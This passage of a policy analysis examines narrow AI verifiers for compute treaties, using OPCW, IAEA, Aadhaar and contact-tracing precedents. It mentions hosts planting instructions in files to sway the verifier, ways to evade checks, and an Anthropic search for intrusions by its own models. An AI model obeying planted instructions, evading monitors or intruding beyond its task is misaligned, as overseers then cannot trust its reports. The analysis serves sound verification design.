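Rowstron emulated the prototype's TEE on an ordinary processor and used a remote commercial model for the reasoning, so the files the verifier opened went to Google. The results therefore show what a strong model can find out under these limits, but not that a sealed machine can do the same. No host tried to cheat, either. Rowstron accepts that a host could plant instructions in its files to sway the verifier, and relies on a signed record of the exchange to expose this afterwards. That might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it would do less to deter a state that needs only three false "no" answers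 to finish a forbidden run.

### Ten false alarms for one real violation

Suppose that one of the year's 1,040 checks covers a real violation. The verifier detects 90% of violations and wrongly answers "yes" in 1% of innocent checks. It will then produce about ten false alarms a year, and the chance that any particular "yes" is right is

$$\frac{1\times0.9}{1\times0.9+1{,}039\times0.01}\approx8\%.$$

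With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about one false alarm a year, and a "yes" would be right about 46% of the time. That percentage falls as the treaty deters more violations. If there were only one violation in ten years, a "yes" from this better verifier would again be right only 8% of the time.

The verifier outputs only "yes" for both the real violation and the ten false alarms, so the inspecting party can't tell which is real. Officials who accused the other state after every alarm would nearly always be wrong, so they would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. If they followed up one in five at random, their chance of investigating the real violation would fall from 90% to 18%.

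Repeating the check would remove errors caused by random variation in the model's output, but it wouldn't help with an innocent but unusual job that looks like training every time. Similarly, the verifier gets three chances to catch a three-week run, but a disguise that works in the first week will probably still work in the third.

A second check could use slightly more information and run only after the first returns a "yes". The first check might estimate a job's computation from job records, and the second might examine the flagged job's code to determine whether it changes a model's weights. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of real violations and 5% of false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first check's.

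| False-alarm rate of the first check | False alarms a year | Chance that a "yes" is right | The same, if the second check confirms it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | about 10 | 8% | 61% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 46% | 94% |
| 0.01% | about 0.1 | 90% | over 99% |

The second check would also clear one in ten of the real violations it reviewed, so overall detection would fall from 90% to 81%. In return, the host would have to expose more only about 11 times a year at the highest rate in the table. Asking eight narrow questions in each second check would add about 90 answers to the 1,040. Letting the verifier distinguish between a strong "yes" and a weak one would reveal less. Rowstron makes a similar suggestion, that the verifier give a probability for each possible result.

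The states could also aim for the lowest false-alarm rate in the table and skip the second check, but they would struggle to confirm they had reached it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 innocent logs with no false alarms. The data centres would take 29 years to produce that many. Testers could use invented logs instead, but these may leave out the unusual jobs that cause false alarms.

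Anthropic used a two-stage search of this kind in 2026 to look for further intrusions by its models in 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. A Claude model then reviewed those.

An earlier, smaller search had missed one intrusion because it left out a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts only while collecting material to share with METR. Better accuracy would not have fixed this, and a narrow verifier can fail the same way whenever its specification leaves out the relevant records.

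### What chemical inspectors miss with a fixed list

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals it controls in three schedules. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) take samples at chemical plants to look for scheduled chemicals that the plants haven't declared. Their main instrument separates a mixture into its components and measures the masses of the molecules and their fragments. Software then compares these masses with those of known substances.

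A complete analysis could reveal a company's trade secrets, so the instrument has a "blinded" mode that recognises only chemicals in the OPCW's own database. In "open" mode, inspectors can also use commercial libraries covering many other substances. Choosing between these modes is similar to choosing between a narrow verifier and a wide one, and the OPCW has published some of its experience with both modes.

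OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-up Period* (2008) covers 13 inspections in 13 countries between September 2006 and March 2008. The plants handled Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses but could also help to make weapons. Eleven inspections used open mode and two used blinded mode. Inspectors found no undeclared scheduled chemicals.

At one plant, however, the database had no data on three of the four Schedule 2 chemicals the plant had declared. If the plant had not declared those three, a blinded instrument would have had no reference data to match them against. This gap is more worrying than a missing entry for a weapon nobody had thought of, because the three chemicals were ordinary commercial products that the treaty already controlled.

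The fixed list could also cause false alarms. In several inspections the instrument found traces of listed chemicals, which the inspectors could explain as impurities because they knew how the plant's process worked. They had no procedure for measuring the amounts. A machine that reported only "listed chemical present" would have left both sides with an unexplained accusation. The OPCW's laboratory calls false positives and process impurities the biggest challenge in this work.

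The treaty's list can also be out of date. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which the schedules did not yet include. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichok agents, and the change took effect in June 2020. Because routine inspections look for scheduled chemicals, a blinded instrument working as designed could have analysed a sample containing such an agent before then and reported nothing, unless someone had already added that agent's data to the database.

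Open mode might not have identified the agent either, because a commercial library may have no entry for a secret weapon. But it would have given a chemist a better chance to notice an unexplained substance and ask about it. The OPCW's laboratory acknowledges that restricted analysis may prevent chemists from fully identifying what a sample contains. The OPCW doesn't restrict itself to scheduled chemicals when it investigates an alleged chemical attack.

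Updating the database takes time because outside experts validate new entries and then the OPCW's Executive Council, made up of member states, has to approve them. According to a 2017 OPCW document, inspectors must also negotiate with the inspected state before using data on unscheduled chemicals. These rules protect companies from a sudden widening of the search, but they give a state time to use a substance that the instruments can't yet identify.

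Inspectors in blinded mode who wanted to consult a commercial library had to reinstall the computer's hard drive and analyse the sample again. OPCW's *New Features in Sampling and Analysis During Schedule 2 Inspections* (2009) describes a more flexible mode, added later, that avoids both steps. If the inspected state agrees, inspectors can look up a compound that has already matched the database, to help confirm or dismiss the match.

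Because the wider search starts from a match, it can't find a chemical that the database lacks. The second check at the data centres has the same weakness, since it happens only after a "yes" from the first. If the specification defined training by listing known training programs, a laboratory that wrote its own program could pass all 52 of its site's yearly checks, however accurate both stages were. It would be better to define training as changing a model's weights, though even that definition might miss a future method that improved a system without changing them.

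### The dispute over deeper access

Many specialists in AI audits want auditors to see much more than a narrow verifier would show them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can't audit a model rigorously if they can only question it and read its replies. With access to the weights, they can attack the model more effectively, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities and study its internal workings. The company's code, data and documents would also help.

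*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, extends this argument from models to whole companies. It recommends that auditors see how a company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. It warns against treating an examination of one component as an examination of the whole. It would also let auditors define their own criteria and change an audit's scope as problems emerge, which a fixed question rules out.

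One proposal defines four levels of assurance for audits. The best current audits reach only the first. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the two highest levels aren't yet feasible, so even auditors with deep access can't give a treaty that kind of certainty today.

METR reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, with different levels of access. For its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal version of a later report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but made no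 redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR, which had access to a private version of the report and much other non-public data, also found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A verifier that could only confirm or reject "the risk is low" would have confirmed it without reporting that the models might have crossed the threshold.

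But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers advance. METR published its main conclusions and described the kinds of evidence left out. Readers were therefore in much the same position as a state that receives a verdict without the logs, except that METR could explain how unsure it was. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

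METR also has the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted. Such a statement reveals very little, and a treaty could borrow the idea by having the verifier report whether the host withheld any requested records.

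Defenders of narrow checks can reply that many small questions can replace a large one. Rowstron's results support this, at least for concrete questions about code. But more questions can leak more information. If each weekly check needed nearly eight questions instead of one, the maximum leakage would rise from about 1,650 bits a year to about 12,500. Asking the extra questions only after a "yes" would avoid most of that increase.

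However, the inspecting party's agent chose each of Rowstron's questions after seeing the previous answers. It would be less able to adapt its questions if a treaty required the states to approve them all beforehand. The states could preserve some flexibility by approving a list of perhaps 50 questions and letting the inspecting party choose from it, but the list would contain only questions the negotiators had thought of.

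The case for deep access is therefore strongest for open-ended claims, such as whether a company manages its risks well. It is weaker for rules about a quantity, such as the amount of computation in undeclared training runs, because the parties can agree on most of the relevant evidence beforehand. The two approaches can also work together. Brundage and colleagues list AI analysis of information too sensitive to share as one way to give auditors deeper access. Occasional audits by people could also find new kinds of cheating, and the states could then agree to add tests for them to the weekly check.

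### Which limits cost most

| Limit, from most to least costly | What the verifier may miss | What recovers some of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question and list of records | Anything outside them | Agreed revisions, occasional human audits |
| No memory between checks | Runs split over weeks or sites | A running total |
| Open code and models | Violations that the host has rehearsed hiding | Hidden selection rules, several models |
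| Search budget | Evidence in files it had no time to open | More time or more computers |
| One-word answer | Almost nothing, but officials can't judge a "yes" | A second check |
| No network or power to act | Almost nothing | Little to recover |

The fixed question and list of records limit detection most, because the verifier cannot detect anything outside them, however capable the model becomes. Keeping no data between checks is the next most serious limit. Without a running total, a state could spread a forbidden run over 200 checks and pass them all. Storing a few numbers and adding them up would expose much of this cheating.

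The effect of openness on detection is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has tested an AI verifier against a state that was trying to beat it. Openness might reduce detection more than any other limit if the host is skilled at cheating, though it makes no difference if the host is honest. The search budget is easier to deal with, since a weekly check could run many times longer than Rowstron's longest audit.

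The model reads the same files whether it outputs a word or a page, though the one-word answer looks like the harshest restriction. The one-word limit makes it harder for officials to act on a "yes", but the second check restores much of that ability. Withholding the power to act does even less harm. It delays the response to a violation, but the verifier is just as likely to find the violation if people decide what to do about it. The lack of a network connection doesn't affect detection either, as long as the host has to bring every record the verifier needs into the room.

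## How narrow verifiers have been widened in practice

The limits on the weekly check do little good if the two states drop them after a few years. Governments have widened several narrow checks, and their records show how it happened and who agreed to it.

Scholars of law and technology call this function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. The paper defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, so nobody has a clear occasion to object, but the result is a different kind of system. Koops notes that the term is also an accusation, since "creep" suggests slowness and stealth.

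A change that treaty members debate and vote for is scope expansion but not function creep by this definition, however large the change. The difference matters to a host because it can refuse an open proposal or ask for something in return, but it may not discover an expansion that nobody decided on until after it has happened. Many real cases fall in between, with some parties deciding openly and others having to accept the result.

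Several scholars doubt that anyone can prevent function creep. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, considers it an inherent feature of innovation. De Vries (2011), in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep*, thinks prevention is almost impossible but that democratic control and checks and balances can limit the abuse. Two rival states share no parliament or court, so most of these safeguards are unavailable to them.

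Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* argues that creep is how algorithmic systems normally work, because their makers build them to be repurposed. This argument is more convincing for a language model than for a neutron counter. The paper's most useful example is the UN World Food Programme, which kept biometric data on people receiving aid in Syria and announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company that also works for intelligence agencies. No system changed, and the programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data, but Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared that the Assad government would take them for American informants. A host may likewise refuse to cooperate because of what a rival could do with a verifier's answers, even if the rival never does it.

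### Four routes to a wider verifier

The two states could widen their weekly check by asking a new question, allowing a more detailed answer, sharing stored data with a new user, or attaching a new consequence to an answer the check already gives. Attestation would reveal only some of these changes.

| Route | Example at the 20 data centres | Would attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| New question | The prompt asks about training for military purposes | Yes, if the hash covers the prompt |
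| Richer answer | The verifier also names the suspicious job | Yes, because the gate's code changes |
| New user of stored data | A trade ministry receives five years of verdicts | No |
| New consequence | A "yes" suspends the site's chip licences | No |

Officials can pass on a list of verdicts, or write a law that refers to them, without touching the code that attestation identifies.

### Nuclear inspectors: from declared material to whole programmes

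International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors originally worked much like financial auditors. A state without nuclear weapons declared its nuclear material, and inspectors measured it, sealed it and compared the results with the operator's books. During routine inspections they could go only to agreed "strategic points" in each facility. Pierre Goldschmidt, then the agency's head of safeguards, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that this system had "tacitly assumed" the state's declaration was complete.

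For about 20 years the agency inspected less than the treaty text allowed. It examined one declared facility at a time and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. The standard agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and negotiators had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material that a state reported. The agreement also lets the agency ask for a special inspection at other locations if the state's information is inadequate.

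In 1991, soon after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret weapons programme. Checks on declared material were unlikely to detect activities that used none of it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this drove policymakers to greatly strengthen the system.

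The International Atomic Energy Agency widened its nuclear inspections in two stages. Between 1991 and 1993, its governing bodies affirmed that existing agreements already gave it the right and the duty to check whether states' declarations were complete. This allowed inspectors to take environmental samples at places they already visited, make more unannounced inspections and study open sources. Other measures needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the agency's Board approved a model Additional Protocol to provide it. A state that accepts the protocol must give information about its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and allow inspectors into any building on a nuclear site at short notice. The protocol also covers research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment.

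The agency had at first checked whether the declared material was still where the state had reported it, and it now also checked whether the state had anything it had not declared. This new check requires judgement, whereas the original can be done almost entirely by measurement. A profile from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, describes the protocol as turning a quantitative system into a qualitative one that assembles a comprehensive picture of a state's nuclear activities.

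That picture now draws on far more than inspections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, counts 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states. One is a database of news reports, scientific papers, social media posts, photographs and videos, updated twice a day. Software ranks each item by its likely relevance before an analyst reviews it. The agency also uses information that states volunteer about one another. The equivalent for the data centres would be to move from adding up FLOP to assessing a country's entire AI programme, partly using tips from rival countries.

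The agency's original limit was partly law and partly habit. The rules on routine access were law, and the new protocol applied only in states that consented to it. But the agency's member states widened the question it had to answer by reading an old agreement more broadly, and some states have since challenged that reading. A precise specification for an AI verifier would leave less room for such reinterpretation, but the treaty around it might still leave plenty, for example if the phrase "effective verification" appeared in one article and the description of the weekly check in another.

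The expansion has also been uneven because it depends on each state's consent. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded for only 75 of those 137 that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether any material was undeclared. An expansion can also be reversed. Iran began applying the protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

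### Chemical weapons in Syria: from whether to who

In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria to determine whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in particular incidents. Its mandate excluded identifying who had used them. By the OPCW's count, the mission has reported on 74 alleged incidents and concluded that chemical weapons were used, or probably used, in 20 of them. Chlorine accounts for 14 of those, and sarin and mustard agent for three each.

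According to the International Peace Institute (2017), one kind of investigation the organisation can conduct under the Chemical Weapons Convention does examine whether a member state has used such weapons. The restriction on this mission was a legal one. Chemists who analysed a sample and interviewed survivors might well have come across evidence of who was responsible, but identifying the culprit was not part of their mandate.

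In 2015 the UN Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify perpetrators. Its head, Edmond Mulet, said in a press conference transcribed in Al-Bab's *Chemical weapons in Syria* that the Mechanism took the mission's findings as its starting point. The mission's question remained the same, but a finding that someone had used sarin could now lead to an accusation against a government.

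Russia blocked an extension of the joint mechanism in November 2017. Chemists kept confirming attacks, but no international body was left to determine who was responsible. Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, reports that the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, called this a "major gap" and favoured giving the task to the OPCW. Russia's UN ambassador replied that only the Security Council, where Russia had a veto, could legitimately set up a new mechanism.

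Supporters of identifying the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria took the matter to the OPCW's own members, none of whom has a veto. In June 2018 a special conference adopted OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) by 82 votes to 24. The decision told the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators, and to preserve information and pass it to UN investigators, a new user for existing data. It also extended the staff's task beyond Syria by letting any member state investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory ask for help in identifying those responsible.

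This expansion was made openly but without consensus. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* records 26 abstentions, and the 82 votes in favour came from fewer than half of the convention's 193 members. Iran argued that the convention gave the organisation no right to assign responsibility. Opponents thought attribution required a formal amendment, while supporters thought the convention already allowed it. China and Russia then proposed a working group to review how the organisation would carry out the decision, and lost by 82 votes to 30. The dispute spread to the budget, which failed in the Executive Council in October and passed in November only after members voted down three amendments from Iran and Russia.

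McLeish also describes how, in April 2018, Dutch intelligence stopped Russian military intelligence officers who had brought equipment close to the OPCW's headquarters and were preparing to break into its networks. This attempt came before the June decision, so the decision can't have caused it. An organisation that holds evidence about attacks is an obvious target whether or not it publishes any names.

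The new Investigation and Identification Team issued its first report in April 2020, attributing several sarin and chlorine attacks to the Syrian air force. The OPCW's Executive Council issued a decision on Syria that July (Arms Control Today, *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*), and the members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. They restored those rights in July 2026, after the fall of Assad, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

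The Fact-Finding Mission still has its original mandate, but a separate team uses its findings to identify the culprits. If the mission had been an AI verifier, both sides could have checked its attestation every week from 2014 onwards and found no change. Syria had accepted a mission that would not assign blame, but the mission's findings contributed to Syria losing its vote.

### Aadhaar: from yes or no to a name and a photograph

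Aadhaar, India's national identity system, gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. In the original check, a bank or food-ration office sent a person's number and fingerprint to a central database, which returned only yes or no. No large public system has come much closer to the restricted outputs of a narrow verifier.

Banks and telephone companies needed more than a "yes" because the law required them to record customers' details, such as their addresses. In 2013 the authority that runs Aadhaar added an electronic "know your customer" service that returned a customer's name, address, date of birth, gender and photograph, with the customer's consent. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 allowed the authority to share this kind of information but not fingerprints or iris scans.

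The database had always held the names and addresses, and a policy had limited its answer to one word. An AI verifier with a deterministic gate similarly holds the host's logs in memory during a check, and changing a few lines of code would let it print them. The Indian authority could add the service without asking the people whose data it held, but a change to the gate would need signatures from both states.

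India's Supreme Court narrowed Aadhaar in September 2018. It upheld the scheme but struck down the provision that let private companies use it on the basis of a contract. It also cut the time the authority could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months. In 2019 Parliament changed the law to let banks and telephone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer volunteered. Rules issued in January 2025 opened identity checks to other private organisations, which must apply for approval and show that their service is in the public interest.

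Each of these steps was public, and the court's ruling had effects. But the commercial demand remained, and within a year lawmakers found wording that satisfied it. The court could not change the fact that a single database could be used to answer nearly any question about a person's identity.

### Contact tracing: who could reach the data

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries built apps with different designs for the same narrow purpose at about the same time, so these apps are a better test of technical limits than the other cases.

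Singapore introduced the contact-tracing app TraceTogether in March 2020. Users' phones recorded which other phones had been nearby and kept the records for 25 days. If a user tested positive, the health ministry could ask for the records and decode them. The government promised to use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could also demand it under the Criminal Procedure Code, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder investigation. This required no change to the app and no new law, because the police already had a general power to obtain evidence when the app was introduced. The officials who made the promise had apparently overlooked that power.

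After public criticism, Parliament limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including murder and terrorism. This still allowed more access than the original promise.

Germany's Luca app recorded visits to restaurants and other venues. It encrypted visitors' contact details so that a venue and a health office had to cooperate to read them. German law reserved such data for tracing infections. In late 2021, police in Mainz who were investigating the death of a man who had fallen after leaving a restaurant asked the health office for data from Luca. The office used the app to obtain the contact details of 21 other guests. Prosecutors later admitted that this had no legal basis.

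Encryption and a clear legal prohibition were not enough to protect Luca's data. The encryption worked as designed, but the people who held the keys used them for a purpose the law forbade. Joint decryption by two rival states would be safer, because a rival state has less reason to help the police than a local restaurant does.

Germany's official Corona-Warn-App left the police almost no data to request. Phones exchanged random codes that changed frequently. When someone reported an infection, a central server published the keys to that person's recent codes, and every other phone checked for a match itself, so no authority had a list of who had met whom. The app gained functions in 2021, including venue check-in and storage for vaccination certificates, but it kept this information on users' phones.

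The two German apps worked under the same government in the same pandemic, so the contrast is fairly strong evidence that data nobody collects is safer than data protected only by a promise about its use. But health offices could not use the Corona-Warn-App to find out who had been at a restaurant, and being able to do so was much of Luca's appeal. The weekly check can't copy the decentralised design completely, because a verifier has to read the logs. Leaving the logs with the host is the closest equivalent, and it protects them from the other state's ministries better than any rule about how they may be used.

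### Does doubt drive the expansion?

Daley suggests a reason why checks between rival states might widen. A host that fears what its rival could infer from the data restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether the host is complying. In the inspecting state, politicians and security officials who must approve the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of espionage and restarts the cycle.

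Better technology does not necessarily stop the cycle. An improved AI system can find more violations in the same data, but it can also extract more secrets. The host judges the risk by the worst case, while the inspecting party still wants more access to resolve its remaining doubts. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

A technical doubt may be real and still serve a political purpose. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, experts knew a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated any remaining chance of it as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs of a test. Both sides made technical claims, but science alone could not determine how much risk was acceptable.

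The same argument could arise over the data centres. If 4% of the weekly checks ended in "cannot tell", there would be about 42 unresolved checks a year. An opponent of the agreement could describe each as a possible hidden training run. A supporter could answer that a forbidden run occupying a whole site takes a little over two weeks, so hiding one would take about three unclear results in a row at that site. If unclear results were independent, the expected number of such sequences at innocent sites would be

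$$20\times50\times0.04^3\approx0.06\ \text{a year}.$$

The opponent could then correctly point out that equipment failures tend to cluster, which makes such sequences more common, and that a state could split a run over several sites.

The history of nuclear inspections supports part of Daley's argument, and North Korea is the closest match. In 1992 the IAEA found inconsistencies between its own measurements and North Korea's first declaration. The agency's Board asked for access to two more sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. In April the Board found that the agency could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material and reported the matter to the Security Council. Doubt led to a demand for access, which led to more resistance, but the doubt came from the inspectors' findings rather than from domestic opponents looking for a pretext.

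Iraq is a worse fit. Inspectors had been confined mostly to declared sites for two decades, which obviously left the rest of each country unexamined, but the rules did not change until inspectors found an actual weapons programme in Iraq. Governments may therefore tolerate a known gap for a long time, then expand inspections greatly after one failure. If so, the greatest danger to a narrow verifier might be a single missed violation that becomes public, and the states should decide in advance how they would respond to one.

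Daley's loop explains less about the OPCW. The members wanted to know who had used chemical weapons. They did not ask for stronger proof of the use itself, which scientists had already established. Restriction did contribute in another way, because Russia's veto closed the existing route to attribution and its opponents created a new one in a forum where Russia could not block them. A state that uses its veto to keep a verifier narrow could get the same response if its rivals can act in another forum.

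Doubts about Syria's declared stockpile are closer to Daley's pattern. The OPCW spent years trying to confirm that the declaration was complete. The 2018 decision was based on the reasoning that Syria could not have declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons, because it had gone on using them. In May 2026 the organisation disclosed that its staff and Syria's interim authorities had found a cache of undeclared weapons from the Assad era (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). By September inspectors had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The demands for more access had been justified, but it took a change of government to uncover the weapons.

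In both the Aadhaar and contact-tracing cases, the data was useful for something else and someone had the power to get it. The loop had little to do with either case. Banks did not ask for names and addresses because they distrusted the yes-or-no answers, and the police in Mainz did not doubt that Luca worked. A verifier between rival states could face both pressures, with doubt pushing it towards more intrusive questions while other agencies notice that its records are useful.

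Daley proposes to slow the loop by testing doubts in advance. Experts would agree on the ways a state might cheat, have independent teams try them, and publish how likely the system is to detect each one. A trusted panel would keep the details secret so that states could not use the tests to learn how to evade detection. Opponents could still object, but they would have to dispute measured detection rates. The nuclear test ban is an encouraging precedent but a slow one, since scientists worked for two decades to prepare its verification system.

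### What four chosen cases can show

All four cases are here because somebody widened, or tried to widen, a narrow check, so they can show how this happens but not how often. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of narrow checks chosen without regard to their outcomes. Some of those checks would have stayed narrow. For example, inspectors under the US-Russian strategic arms treaties never used their radiation detectors on a warhead.

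None of these cases involves a machine that two rivals run under a bilateral agreement. The OPCW's members could outvote Russia and Syria, and India's government did not need the consent of each person in its database. In the running example, either state could block a new question by refusing to sign it, so the mandate could not be widened by majority vote, as the OPCW's was. But refusing to sign would not stop the other state from circulating old verdicts among its ministries or imposing new sanctions because of them. For a bilateral verifier, widening that requires no change to the machine therefore looks more dangerous than the history of the IAEA would suggest.

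Some of the expansions were clearly improvements. The IAEA's original system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Baker finds no known major failures of the stronger system that combines comprehensive agreements with Additional Protocols, though there may be failures nobody has discovered. Governments wanted inspections to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and a check that ignored undeclared sites served that purpose poorly. Each state could also decide whether to accept the protocol.

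Attribution in Syria also served the purpose of the treaty, since a ban on chemical weapons deters few governments if nobody will name the one that breaks it. But it divided the OPCW, which had to vote on its budget. Whether the benefit justified that division depends partly on how much the OPCW needs Russia's and China's cooperation elsewhere. The undeclared weapons found in 2026 strengthen the case for the 2018 decision, but they don't settle whether a majority should be able to add such a power without amending the treaty.

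Aadhaar's more detailed answer saved many people from having to prove their address on paper. It also gave companies personal data that the original check had withheld, so its value depends on how freely customers could refuse. Police access to TraceTogether data is the hardest to defend. Solving a murder is a good aim, but people had installed the app for an unrelated reason, and the government had told them the police would not have access.

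Baker's reading of the nuclear record makes it harder to promise that a verifier will stay narrow. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system whose authorities and precedents would let states close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

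This is sensible advice for governments that expect to need stronger checks later, and Iraq shows why they might need them. But it makes the weekly question about undeclared training runs look like the first step toward broader checks. A state that agreed to the check because it was narrow would want to know in advance which additions its rival had in mind, and whether it could refuse them without losing the whole agreement.

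## Ways to lock the scope and what each lock costs

The two states could try to lock the verifier's scope when they build it. A device that can do only one job stays narrow even if later governments want it to do more. A platform that accepts new programs can be updated as AI changes, but its operators can also use it to answer new questions.

Some ordinary equipment is single-purpose by design. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper on the risks of scanning people's phones, cites speed cameras that only detect speeding at one location and copier software that blocks copying banknotes. It also mentions police interfaces to mobile networks that support only a limited number of wiretaps, a limit much like a query budget.

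Cankaya wants the opposite for AI. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires that engineers be able to reprogram the screening as rules change, without new hardware. The network taps do a single fixed job, but the evidence they commit the host to is detailed enough to test compliance with almost any rule. Cankaya's sample rules include a list of approved models and a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Enforcing the second list requires a machine to read what people ask a model to do. That is much more intrusive than adding up computation, but a check that only adds up computation would not help enforce such rules.

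### Sandia's attempt at both

Nuclear engineers have the same problem, because they design instruments for treaties that nobody has negotiated yet. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* that a single-purpose device may not measure what the treaty allows, and that negotiations are too short to develop another one. If a treaty needed several measurements, both sides would also have to inspect several instruments, which would raise the cost and the chance of human error.

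Their alternative, at Sandia National Laboratories, is a set of simple modules that engineers can combine in different ways. Data flows through them in one direction, so a processor with a hidden program can't send commands back to the detector. Before the data reaches the processor, another module sorts the radiation counts into a small number of bands. Physical switches on that module could set the edges of the bands. The last module displays only what the parties have agreed to show.

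The sorting module is the most useful part of this design for an AI verifier because it limits what a reprogrammed processor could find out. The two states could put a small fixed device in front of the language model to remove all text written by or for users and pass on only totals, such as the number of tokens each job processed. If someone then changed the prompt to ask about political opinions, the model would have no user text to examine. The device would also remove useful evidence, since token counts alone may not distinguish a chatbot service from a site producing synthetic training data.

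Sandia's later designs make the processor reprogrammable. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a new file. The same hardware can serve different sensors, so the parties don't need a new inspection procedure for each instrument.

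The next step was to divide the supply of parts. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the host provides the hardware that handles secret data and the inspecting party provides the firmware, the program that runs on it. Each side also brings its own unit for communicating with users. The host knows that its hardware contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspecting party knows that its program calculates the result. This protects against leaks and false answers more than against scope expansion, because the inspecting party could write firmware for a different measurement. The host would still have to read and approve every version.

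The data centres could use a similar mixture. The filter in front of the model and the gate behind it would be fixed hardware, while the model and prompt could change if both states signed the new version. Cankaya thinks checking signatures on a program is simple enough for very small, secure hardware, even when the program is complex.

### Seven locks

| Lock | Who could undo it | How fast | How visible | Main cost |
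|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-function hardware | Whoever can replace the device | Months or longer | High, if both sides inspect it | Slow repairs |
| Every party's signature | All the parties together | Hours, once they agree | High to the parties, low to everyone else | One party can block a repair |
| A separate device for each question | The parties, by admitting another device | Months | High | Repeated inspections |
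| Expiry date | The parties, by renewing | Hours, once they agree | High | Checks may lapse |
| Public record of changes | Either party, by leaving something out | At once | Low if the machine stays the same | Helps cheats to prepare |
| Hard limit on output bits | The parties, by changing the gate | Hours for software, months for a chip | High | No explanations |
| Host custody of the data | The host, or anyone who steals the data | Minutes | Low | The host can destroy evidence |

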